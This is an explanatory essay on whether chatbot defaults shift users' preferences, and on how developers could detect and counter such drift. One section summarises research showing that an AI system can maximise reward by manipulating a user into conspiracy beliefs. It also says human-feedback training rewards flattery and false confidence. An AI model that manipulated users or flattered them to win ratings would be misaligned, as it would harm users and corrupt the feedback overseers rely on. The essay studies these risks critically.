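The argument does not imply that people will accept whatever default they are given. Sunstein and Thaler agree that no default would persuade most people to save 99% of their income. Similarly, few chatbot users would come to like wrong answers, but many might be content with answers of any length between 100 and 400 words.

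Critics of the inevitability argument accept that every environment influences choices, but they see a moral difference between layouts designed to affect behaviour and layouts that were not, because only the designed ones put people under another person's control. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, reply with a narrower version of the argument. If a cafeteria manager can reliably predict the effect of every layout, including the existing one, then leaving the food where it is means selecting that layout's effects, so keeping the layout is no more innocent than changing it. A novice who understands the effect of only one technique cannot use this defence, because he could have chosen not to use that technique.

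A developer that has tested several answer styles on users is in the position of the expert manager. But Ivanković and Moles conclude only that such a developer may choose among the styles. Their conclusion does not establish which style the developer should choose, or how much users' later choices reveal about what they want.

Sunstein and Thaler's car insurance example shows why choices made under a default can mislead. New Jersey's default policy was cheaper and restricted the right to sue, and about 20% of drivers paid for the full right. Pennsylvania's default included the full right, and 75% of drivers kept it. Someone with records from Pennsylvania alone would conclude that most drivers value the right to sue.

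### Learning, adapting and being swayed

A preference can change because a person learns what they like. Suppose a student has always asked for the formula first. A chatbot starts with a worked example by default, the student understands the topic faster, and from then on they ask every tutor for examples. The default changed the student's preference only by giving them a reason to prefer examples.

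People can also stop wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation and compared it to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster meant an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of an unreachable wish. For example, a novelist whose chatbot keeps breaking up her long sentences, whatever she asks, might stop asking after a month and say that long sentences were self-indulgent anyway. If developers count only satisfied wishes, withholding a feature until people no longer want it does not hurt their results.

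Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that deliberately changing one's own tastes leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. The novelist's preferences would look incoherent if she still admired long sentences in everyone else's books.

In other cases, a feature influences people even though they think it should not. A user might give higher ratings to answers that begin by praising the question. If shown the same answer with and without the praise, the user would say that the praise should not matter and would want to change the rating.

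All three people might give the same thumbs-up, so a developer cannot tell from the click alone which kind of change has occurred. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people whose answers to moral questions change over time. A later answer may reflect a better-formed preference, which a developer should follow, or less careful attention to the information, in which case the developer might reasonably ignore the answer.

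### When an AI system can change what a person wants

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the problem with a decision model. In the standard version, a system takes actions, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. In their version, the reward function can also change, and the system's actions can affect how it changes. The same person can then score the same action differently at different times.

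In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Bob scores the actions like this:

| Bob's current views | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original views and the system adds up the scores he gives at each of H steps:

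```
always do nothing              = 10 × H
always show conspiracy theories = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)
```

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing Bob the theories scores 0. Over three steps, showing him the theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and over ten steps the scores are 800 and 100. A developer who assumes that Bob's preferences are fixed would see only a rising total and conclude that the system was learning to serve him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions, where the person can't change back. If the person can give higher average scores in the long run after changing than they ever could without changing, a system that plans far enough ahead will always score highest by changing them.

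Unless scores from the two Bobs are comparable, we can't conclude from the numbers that Bob is better off as a believer. They may not be comparable, because the original Bob could exaggerate his objection to prevent the change, and the believer could exaggerate his enthusiasm in return.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose preferences count. The table shows what an AI should do under each notion over three or more steps if Bob starts with his original views.

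| Preferences that count | Recommendation for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Show the theories | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those held at the end | Show the theories | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those held at the start | Do nothing | Would keep Bob a believer if he began as one |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Can still push people into things they regret |
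| Those held at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Do nothing | Rules out helpful influence, such as teaching |
| Those held now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Misses delayed costs, as with clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| All possible ones, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

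Using the starting preferences looks safe for Bob, but it fails in the example of Derek, who dreams of becoming a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

According to Carroll and colleagues, reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the second notion in the table, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Anything in the answer that makes them judge it more favourably counts in its favour, including flattery and false confidence. Personalisation doesn't remove this problem because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, an assistant that adapts to each user still aims to satisfy the preferences it has inferred so far.

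Slow drift towards a default style can happen without any such reward, because exposure alone changes users' tastes in the loop Wei and colleagues describe. Removing the incentive to influence people would therefore not be enough to stop the drift.

### The same numbers with the opposite verdict

The most important result in Carroll and colleagues' work may be a comparison between Bob and Diana. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once energised, she is glad of them and wants more. Her scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and Bob's system to leave him alone.

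No rule that uses only these numbers can give both answers. The model may leave out whatever makes the cases different, such as the fact that the theories are false or that exercise is beneficial. Carroll and colleagues accept this possibility, but doubt that developers could find and record everything relevant. For the same reason, a statistic calculated from ratings alone cannot show whether a change in taste is a corruption.

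Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise the most cautious of the eight notions because following it would often mean doing nothing. They regard influence on preferences as normal and propose limits on it. One restricts how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, does not reject what happened.

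Both limits depend on choices that Kanwal and Tran leave open. Their baseline might be no intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. They acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone who is already addicted. For a user who now likes bulleted answers, the baseline could be life without chatbots or a year with a rival chatbot. If the rival also uses bullets, the measured influence could be large against the first baseline and close to zero against the second.

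### Four tests that can disagree

The most familiar test is whether people endorse the change on reflection. Thaler and Sunstein argue that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) examines a case in which this standard supports either of two defaults. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap Bronze health plan, and she prefers it. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive Gold plan instead, she would have preferred that. Either preference would pass the endorsement test, even though the default determines which one she has.

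Two further tests are whether the person keeps the preference after giving the alternatives a fair try and whether their earlier self would have approved. Suppose a lawyer has always preferred plain paragraphs. Her firm's chatbot answers in lists, and after six months she likes lists better.

| Test | What happens | Verdict on her new taste |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | She learns that the default may have changed her taste, and is glad it did | Sound |
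| Trying alternatives | She spends two weeks with paragraphs and goes back to lists | Sound |
| Swapping the default | With a chatbot that used paragraphs, she would still prefer paragraphs | Corrupted |
| Earlier self | Six months ago she would have called lists lazy | Corrupted |

Each test can give the wrong answer. Users judge a change after it has affected them, so someone who has come to like flattery may endorse it. Rejection is more informative, as with the user who wanted to change a rating after noticing the praise. Trying alternatives helps separate taste from inertia, but two weeks may be too short for users to get used to paragraphs, and six months might give them a new taste for paragraphs.

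The earlier self can be wrong too. Sunstein describes a man who enjoyed phoning while driving until vivid warnings made him stop, and who now can't imagine why anyone would do it. His earlier self would have objected to the change, but few people would call the new preference corrupt. Swapping the default can also make learning look like corruption. The student who discovered worked examples might never have wanted them if the chatbot had always begun with formulas. The swap shows that the preference depends on the default, but that isn't enough to show that the preference is corrupt.

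For cases like Mary's, Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people actively choose. The economist Robert Sugden objects to the idea of a rational inner self whose hidden preferences a planner could discover. Sunstein replies that the standard still rules out options people dislike once they have them, even if it can't determine which of two options is better when people would like either one.

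Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, apply the swap to whole populations. Suppose a company wants to use customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% allow it, and when they have to opt out, 65% do. If chance decides who gets which default, and neither default drives people away from the option it favours, the population divides into three groups:

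```
allow it under either default   = 40%
refuse it under either default  = 100% − 65% = 35%
follow the default              = 65% − 40% = 25%
```

Goldin and Reck treat only the first two groups as having revealed a preference. Of these people, 40/75, or 53%, favour sharing their data. Nobody knows what the other quarter prefer, so the figure for everyone lies somewhere between 40% and 65%. That quarter may not resemble the rest. In Goldin and Reck's pension data, the employees most sensitive to the default were more likely to want to join the plan.

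The method assumes that the default changes what people choose but not what they prefer, which is false when preferences drift. If the same percentages described a taste for lists after a year of use, a quarter of users would sincerely like whichever style they had been given. Researchers could not find a preference independent of the default in those users, because only the other three-quarters would still have one.

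### Harm to users and error in the data

People who worry about corrupted preferences may object that the change harms the user or that it misleads whoever learns from the user's ratings, and a change can do one without doing the other.

The lawyer's taste for lists probably does her no harm. It is her own, she endorses it, and her chatbot satisfies it. But her ratings would mislead a developer who treated them as independent evidence that lists suit lawyers, since the developer's own default produced the taste. The student's ratings have a similar limitation, even though the student benefited from learning from worked examples. They are good evidence that examples work better for the student than formulas, but they are not evidence about methods the chatbot has never shown.

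Someone who enjoyed being told they were right long before chatbots existed may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up. That rating accurately records their preference, but training on it could still do harm, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments with agreeable models suggest.

Tests of whether a preference is really the user's own, such as whether the user endorses it, are therefore more useful for judging harm than for judging data. The test for data is whether a rating, however sincere, would have been different under another default.

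How much a default's effect on preferences matters depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose 65% of users prefer lists after a year with lists as the default, but 40% would have preferred them after a year with paragraphs as the default. The developer can use the 65% figure to predict what existing users will like tomorrow, but not to decide which style to give new users, because it already includes the effect of making lists the default.

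## How could preference drift be detected?

Suppose a chatbot's users picked the longer of two answers 50% of the time last year and pick it 55% of the time now. Usage data can't show whether the chatbot's own long default answers caused the change, because at least four causes would raise the figure in the same way.

| What changed | Pattern that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The model now writes better long answers | People prefer the new long answers but judge last year's answers as they did before |
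| Different people joined | Newcomers differ from earlier users on their first day, while each person's choices stay about the same |
| Anchored ratings | Choices follow whichever default people have just been reading, and the difference fades soon after the default goes |
| Preference drift | People who had different defaults, assigned at random, still judge identical answers differently weeks later |

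Several of these can happen at once, so a good test estimates the size of each. Ordinary quality checks probably won't help. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their preferences, and that the resulting instability affected reward models without visibly changing standard metrics.

### Random defaults, then a common one

Google's search advertising team had a similar problem. Companies usually run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Extra ads can look profitable in a short test, but over months people may learn to ignore them. Running the test for longer isn't enough to detect this, according to Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The direct effect of the extra ads varies with the season and with other updates, and even small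 variations can hide a slow change in the users. The team found it "basically impossible" to correct for these variations with statistical models.

One team gave two groups different versions, usually for about three months, and then gave both groups the same version in what it called a post-period. Any difference that remained had to come from what people had seen earlier. A chatbot company could give half its users long answers and half short ones, then move everyone to one default and ask them to judge the same pairs of answers. Measuring after a day, two weeks and a month would show how much of the difference was anchoring.

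A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, so the Google team added another comparison. Each day they randomly drew a new group from a large pool of users who almost always saw the old version, and showed them the new one. That day, this group and the long-term group saw the same version, but they had mostly seen different versions before. The comparison would be less reliable for a chatbot, since someone who suddenly gets a long answer may react to the surprise.

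Google used such studies to justify cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) also reports that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen, apparently because they were learning what to expect. A post-period can therefore reveal a lasting change, but it can't show whether the change is learning or something worse.

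The random assignment has to be by person. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests of coding agents that assigned a version to each new conversation, so one user could try several. This is an efficient way to compare agents, but it leaves no group of users who have used only one version. Even assignment by account is imperfect, because people open second accounts or use a rival chatbot at work. This makes the groups more alike, so drift would look smaller than it is.

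### Holdouts and staggered releases

Online platforms sometimes keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on an earlier version after everyone else has moved on. A holdout can show the combined effect of many small changes over a year. To detect preference drift, the developer would have to ask the holdout and the other users to rate the same saved answers, since otherwise the two groups would be rating different products.

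Long holdouts are expensive. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that WeChat Search, the search service in the Chinese messaging app, ran only two long-term experiments on single changes during the period studied, partly because of the cost. A chatbot company would also have to keep an old model running. It would be cheaper to keep the old style on the new model by instructing it to answer at the previous length.

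Users leaving the product can also look like drift. Suppose 50 users prefer long answers and 50 prefer short ones. If ten of those who prefer short answers quit, the share preferring long answers rises to 56%, although nobody's taste has changed. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a related case, in which a streaming service adds advertisements. Clicks per remaining user rose at first and then returned almost to normal, which looked harmless, but total value fell because users were leaving. A drift study should therefore compare everyone it originally assigned, and pay those who left to come back and rate.

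In a staggered release, randomly chosen groups get the new default in different weeks. The developer can then compare people who have the same default today but different amounts of exposure:

```
learned effect after 8 weeks = average for the group that switched 8 weeks ago
                             − average for the group that switched today
```

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes this method and a simpler alternative that needs no staggering. The alternative compares how much the treated group changed over time with how much the control group changed. Microsoft uses it to look for such effects in many experiments at once, but it can give wrong results if the season affects the two groups differently.

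One of their examples shows how misleading early behaviour can be. Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with one that opened a mail app. Clicks rose by 28%, then fell quickly over the following days. The team concluded that people had been clicking in confusion, and stopped the test. Early positive feedback on a new chatbot style could be just as short-lived.

A staggered rollout stops working once the last group has switched, because no unexposed users remain for comparison. Sadeghi and colleagues also warn against simply plotting results by days of use, since the people who have used the model on the most days are probably the most loyal. If a company releases a model to paying subscribers first, the rollout is staggered but not random.

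### A fixed set of answers

Examination boards have long had to separate a change in the test from a change in the people taking it. If this year's students score higher than last year's, they may be better students or the exam may be easier. Boards solve this with test equating, which means putting some of the same questions in both years' exams. If both groups do equally well on the shared questions, the rest of the new exam was probably easier. If this year's students also do better on the shared questions, they are probably stronger.

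A developer could save several hundred pairs of answers, never change them, and collect new ratings every few months. Suppose last year's raters chose the longer answer in 50% of the saved pairs. If this year's raters do the same while approval of the live product rises, the model's answers have probably improved. If the ratings of the saved pairs change, something about the raters has changed, and the developer can compare two kinds of rater:

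- Returning raters show whether the same people judge differently than before.
- New raters, recruited in the same way each time, show whether the wider population has changed.

If returning raters move to 55% and new raters stay at 50%, the cause may be either exposure or the experience of rating. If both groups move to 55%, the cause is probably more general and could include chatbots that the new raters used elsewhere. The fixed set therefore works best when the raters' defaults are also assigned at random.

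Returning raters remember pairs, get faster and get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who labelled small photographs with 94.9% accuracy on average. For 18 of them, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a single session. A developer should mix saved pairs with new ones, shuffle their order and show each person a different part of the set each time.

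The saved answers can also age, much as a shared exam question becomes easier if its answer leaks, which examiners check for. An answer about current events goes out of date, and one that impressed people in 2024 may look poor beside a newer model's. Pairs in which both answers age equally, such as two explanations of photosynthesis, should last longer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends something similar, calibration tasks and periodic audits, when annotators' labels change over time.

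### Criteria written first and sources hidden

Anchoring is less of a problem if people say what they want before they see any answer. After eight weeks with different defaults, people in both groups could read a question and either write down how long a good answer should be or write their own ideal answer. A difference between the groups could not then be a reaction to an answer on the screen.

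Criteria written in advance can miss preferences about style, because people often don't think of style until they see it. The dietitians, for example, listed no formatting criteria. People may also ask for short answers and then choose long ones. Written criteria are therefore a useful check on the blind comparisons but can't replace them.

Hiding the source of an answer prevents a familiar name from influencing people's choices. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 Americans discussed a personal situation with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, labelled only as Models A, B and C in random order, and then chose which to continue with. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave a similar choice real consequences. Participants chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a future conversation,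 knowing that the choice would count for a randomly selected 1% of them.

Researchers can also hide differences in style by rewriting both answers with the same layout and length. If people still prefer one, they like its content, but if the preference disappears, the style was responsible. This method can't measure a preference for long answers, because it removes differences in length. Regular users may also recognise their usual chatbot from its phrasing, even without a label.

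### A study of short and long answers

These methods work best together. The following study would test whether eight weeks of long default answers make people prefer long answers.

1. Recruit people who have rarely used a chatbot, and randomly give half a default of about 100 words and half a default of about 300 words. Both groups use the same model. Anyone can ask for a different length, and the analysis keeps them in their original group.
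2. After eight weeks, move everyone to a common default of about 180 words for another four weeks.
3. At the end of week 8 and again at the end of week 12, ask everyone to write down their ideal length for answers to several questions. Then show them 20 unlabelled pairs of answers, with different pairs each time, and ask which answer they prefer.
4. Match each pair for content. An editor lists the points an answer should make and writes a shorter and a longer version containing all of them. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study checks that neither version has extra facts or mistakes.

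The main result is the difference between the groups in how often they choose the longer answer. If the groups differ at week 8 but no longer differ by week 12, that would suggest anchoring or a taste that fades quickly. A difference that remains at week 12 would be good evidence of drift. The long-answer group might instead choose longer answers less often because they had grown tired of them.

The study should be able to detect a small shift, such as 50% in one group and 52% in the other. In the earlier example of two equally good styles, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a 52% vote would be enough to raise a style from 50% of a model's answers to 69%. The usual formula for the number of ratings per group is

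```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48] / (0.52 − 0.50)²
  ≈ 7.85 × 0.4996 / 0.0004
  ≈ 9,800
```

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. Because the formula divides by the square of the shift, detecting a shift of 1 percentage point would take about 39,000 ratings per group.

The formula assumes that every rating is independent, as if each came from a different person. But someone who likes long answers will choose them again and again, so their twentieth rating adds less information than their first. With m ratings per person, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of

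```
1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

where ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. For 20 ratings each, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Ratings per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,800 | 490 |
| 0.05 | 19,100 | 960 |
| 0.2 | 47,100 | 2,350 |

Asking each person for more ratings helps only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.2, the study needs at least 1,960 people per group, no matter how many pairs each person judges. It also needs several hundred different pairs, or the result might depend on a few unusual ones.

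Dropout further increases the number of people the study would have to recruit. In a four-week British trial, 89% of participants finished, compared with 39% (981 of 2,539) in a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT. At a correlation of 0.05, the study would have to recruit about 1,080 people per group at the British completion rate and about 2,500 at the OpenAI and MIT rate. Dropout is especially damaging if people who dislike long answers leave one group more than the other, and recruiting more people doesn't fix that.

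Even a clear result would apply only to length and to eight weeks of use. A developer could not assume that bullet points or flattery have the same effect.

### Why release dates are weaker evidence

A cheaper approach is to look for changes in usage around a new model's release, as Qiu and colleagues did with WildChat. The main problem is that everyone switches at once, leaving no users on the old version for comparison. The launch also brings publicity and new users, which could themselves change usage.

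This method is also worst at detecting gradual changes like drift. If a new default raises the preference for long answers by 2 points over eight weeks, the trend becomes steeper by only a quarter of a point per week, which is easy to miss in noisy data. By contrast, a model's new ability to handle long documents well could change people's requests by several points overnight without changing anyone's taste.

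Analysts can check whether other events coincided with a model release, follow the same users before and after it, and repeat the test at several releases. Qiu and colleagues note that rival companies' launches did not coincide with the updates they studied, but they still describe their results as early-stage evidence. Release dates are more useful for deciding what to test in an experiment than for establishing cause. A release would provide much stronger evidence if the developer gave the new model to a random half of users eight weeks early.

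### What researchers have already tried

No one appears to have published the full test, which would randomly assign users a default style, later switch them all to a common default, and have them choose blind between matched answers. Two experiments, each a month long, come close.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the British trial. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford assigned 2,028 adults to versions of a Llama model that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They set each version's style by adjusting the model's internal activity, so users couldn't easily change the style through conversation. Participants chatted for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each session.

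At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. If exposure made people like whatever they were given, both should have risen. The cold group's ratings fit preference drift, but the warm group's look more like boredom. Ratings of helpfulness did not show the same pattern.

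However, each person rated only their own version, so a rise from 60 to 64 might mean that people liked the cold style more or that they had lowered their expectations of chatbots in general. Kirk and colleagues also found that people who used warm versions were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship, even as they found the conversations less engaging. They measured this at the end of the month, not after a break.

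OpenAI took part in the other experiment, in which people used specially configured ChatGPT accounts for 28 days (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). Some chatted by text, and others used a voice with an assigned personality. One set of instructions made the voice "delightful, spirited, and captivating", and another made it formal and efficient (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). The trial's main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, dependence and problematic use.

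In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the same trial to study whether people would choose AI for discussing personal issues. The share of participants who would do so rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose by 11.6 points among those told to discuss personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those given impersonal ones, so the topic of conversation seems to have mattered more than using ChatGPT in itself. But among those who finished, the two groups already differed at the start, by 31.6% to 20.2%. Uneven dropout may explain this gap, which chance would rarely produce in groups of about 330. The analysis adjusted for participants' initial answers, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

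Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments in which people were randomly assigned to talk about an emotional experience with either an AI system or a stranger for five minutes. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI and 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger said they would choose AI next time. The researchers ran the month-long study partly because this difference might only reflect the most recent experience. But they asked the final question at the end of the 28 days, so how long the change lasts is still unknown.

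### Who could run the tests

Chatbot companies are in the best position to detect preference drift. They can assign defaults at random, recognise returning accounts and show people saved pairs of answers. OpenAI's trial already did the hardest part by giving people different versions for a month. A drift study would mainly need to add blind comparisons and a follow-up.

Outside groups can run the user half of the test. Kirk and colleagues used an open-weight model, and Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot to study hidden persuasion. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a commercial chatbot's answers. Such an extension could shorten answers for a random half of volunteers while everyone in the study uses their normal chatbot for their normal work. However, people who volunteer to install it may not be typical.

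Existing public datasets are much less useful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that these datasets normally contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with a timestamp. They don't reliably identify the rater and usually leave out what the rater had seen before. Without that history, researchers can't compare raters by what they were exposed to.

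The companies that employ raters may know who rated what and when, but not which chatbots those people use at home. Asking raters a short question about this before each session would be an easy first step. Only the developer can check whether those ratings were used to train a later model.

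## Which designs could counter the drift?

A developer that suspects preference drift can change the product, how it collects ratings, or how it trains on them. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies against drift itself. The evidence comes from pension enrolment, writing experiments, film ratings and simulations, and most of it concerns related effects, such as how similar people's ideas become.

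### Asking people to choose

The simplest way to stop people keeping a default is not to have one. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied an American company that had done this almost by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. Only about 5% failed to return it, although the company didn't punish those who ignored it. The company then moved enrolment to a telephone line for convenience, and employees who never called stayed out of the plan.

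Three months after joining the company, 69% of the employees who had received the form were in the plan, compared with 41% of those hired a year later. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, so many of the later employees had probably wanted to join but put it off. The form's deadline doesn't seem to have made people choose carelessly, since on average their contribution rates were close to those that similar employees reached after 30 months under the telephone system. The company improved the plan after the first group joined, but that should have raised enrolment in the later group.

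A chatbot could show new users one answer in several formats and ask which they would like from then on. Their choices would also be useful preference data, because this chatbot has not yet influenced their taste. But the chosen format then becomes their default, so exposure can still strengthen their liking for it.

In the pension researchers' economic model, a required choice works better when people want very different things and tend to procrastinate, and a default works better when people know less than whoever sets it. Answer length probably fits the first case, while choosing between models called Sol and Luna fits the second, at least for someone who has used neither. *Nudging to donate organs* argues that a required choice respects people's own judgement better than opt-in or opt-out rules, but concedes that it is coercive and can force people into a hard decision. Asking users one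 question about layout is a mild imposition, though they may need to answer it again once they have more experience.

### Variety on the screen

A developer could also keep a default but vary it at random. In the two-style example, indifferent users drifted because the model initially used one style 60% of the time. If the developer instead showed them each style half the time, their tastes would move towards an even split.

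Giving each user one randomly chosen style would not prevent the drift. Each group would drift towards its own style, and the changes would cancel out in the average only if both styles were equally habit-forming. Varying the style from answer to answer exposes everyone to both, but it makes the product inconsistent and gives long answers to people who need short ones. A compromise would be to vary perhaps 5% of answers, and only for users who haven't stated a preference. This would barely reduce exposure to the default, but it would produce ratings of the alternatives.

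Another option is to show together several answers or suggestions that differ from each other. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 people wrote two short essays alone, with one AI assistant, or with two. The single assistant was either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT‑5.2. The pair consisted of both models, each with a different role. On an argumentative essay, for example, one raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence.

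The researchers found that the ideas in different people's essays had an average similarity of 0.735 when people wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. One assistant made ideas slightly more alike, and two apparently did not, though the difference between one and two could be chance (p = 0.065). Essays improved by similar amounts with one assistant and two, but GPT‑5.2 did most of the grading and may have favoured essays it had helped with. People with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

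Kumar and colleagues changed both the number of assistants and their roles, so either change could explain the result. More suggestions from one source may not be enough to counter the drift. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers could get up to five story openings from a single model, and their stories still became more alike.

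Pairing dissimilar answers also makes preference data more informative. *The Diversity Problem in Preference Learning*, a blog post, points out that people voting on pairs of answers mostly see a model's common outputs, so its rare ones seldom get a chance to win. A developer could deliberately pair a bulleted answer with a plain one, but this requires generating a second answer and asking the user to read it.

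### Asking before showing a draft

A chatbot could ask what the user wants, or wait for their own ideas, before it shows any text. In *Timing Matters (2025)*, 60 people listed ideas supporting a claim. Half could use a language model from the start, and the rest had to think alone first. Those who thought first had less overlap with the model's ideas (0.65 against 0.90 on a measure of shared wording) and felt more strongly that the result was their own, but they took over two minutes longer.

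Some of the reduced overlap is unavoidable, since people can't copy ideas they haven't seen. Their later work without help is a better test. Wong et al. found that people who developed their own ideas before improving them with ChatGPT were more original on a second, unaided task than people who had used ChatGPT freely or not at all. This order may not help with every task. *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students*, a trial with 112 students, reports that taking turns with AI harmed their storytelling.

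Showing a recommendation can also change how much evidence people demand. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a system that recommended an answer with one that helped people test their own hypotheses. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but those who saw recommendations settled for weaker evidence. Experts were as susceptible as novices. A developer that checked only whether people reached the right answer would have missed the effect.

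Offering suggestions only when the user asks is a weaker safeguard. *Who Owns the Text? (2026)* tested such an editor, which suggested one sentence at a time. The 176 participants still felt less ownership of text they wrote with its help, by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale, though they wrote different kinds of document with and without help. Matching suggestions to each person's earlier writing restored about 0.4 points but raised the share of AI text by 5 percentage points. Personalisation may therefore make people more comfortable with a default while increasing its influence on their writing.

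Encouraging users to write longer prompts can increase their sense of ownership over the result, according to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership (2025)*, but more effort on prompts may not make their work much more varied. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI (2026)*, participants rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time on prompts in one study without a matching gain in variety. Most of the variety they recovered seems to have come from editing the text themselves, and their work was still more alike than that of people writing alone.

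### Finding raters with little exposure

Anchored ratings and drift would distort preference data less if raters had seldom seen the current model's style, but such raters are hard to find. Abdulhai and colleagues report that over a billion people have adopted language models, and people who never use a chatbot still read AI-written emails and articles. Developers also want raters who can judge code or legal advice, and professionals with those skills are especially likely to use AI at work.

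The remaining non-users are probably unusual in other ways. Some will be older or have poor internet access, and others will avoid AI on principle. Exposure might therefore not explain a gap between their ratings and those of regular users. Weighting the panel to match the population's ages and occupations would adjust only for those measured differences. Behaviour also varies with AI experience. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, people with more experience relied more on AI suggestions and produced more similar work.

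Looking for raters who haven't used the current model is more practical. A developer could recruit people who use a rival chatbot, or collect ratings of a new style before releasing it. Recruiting a rival's users works less well if the two chatbots write in much the same way.

Some raters recruited online may also be AI systems. Kumar and colleagues recruited 614 people for a separate mathematics experiment, and only 315 passed their attention and authenticity checks. They suspect that many of the failures were automated respondents. With such respondents on a panel, researchers could mistake a model's preferences for those of people who had never used one.

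### Weighting choices by the chance of display

A developer should at least record which default each person had, which answers appeared, and how likely each was to appear. With those records, it can correct for people rating only the answers they see. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied the standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, to recommender systems. This method divides each rating by the probability of obtaining it.

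Suppose a chatbot usually answers programming questions in bullet points and personal questions in paragraphs. The developer wants to know how many people would approve if every answer had bullet points. To keep the example simple, everyone rates the answer they get.

| | Programming questions | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number asked | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a bulleted answer | 90% | 10% |
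| Bulleted answers shown | 90 | 10 |
| Thumbs-up for those answers | 72 | 3 |

The raw approval rate for bullets is 75 out of 100, or 75%. The weighted estimate is

```
(72 / 0.9 + 3 / 0.1) / 200 = (80 + 30) / 200 = 55%
```

Each thumbs-up for a bulleted answer to a personal question counts ten times, because for every person who saw bullets, nine others asked a similar question and didn't see them. The raw approval figure for bullets was too high because the chatbot mostly used bullets where people liked them.

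The correction makes the estimate noisier. One more thumbs-up on a personal question would raise the weighted figure by 5 percentage points but the raw figure by only 1. The correction also fails if the chance of display is zero. If the chatbot never used bullets for personal questions, there would be no ratings of them to weight. A fixed default creates this gap, which is a good reason to vary a small share of answers at random.

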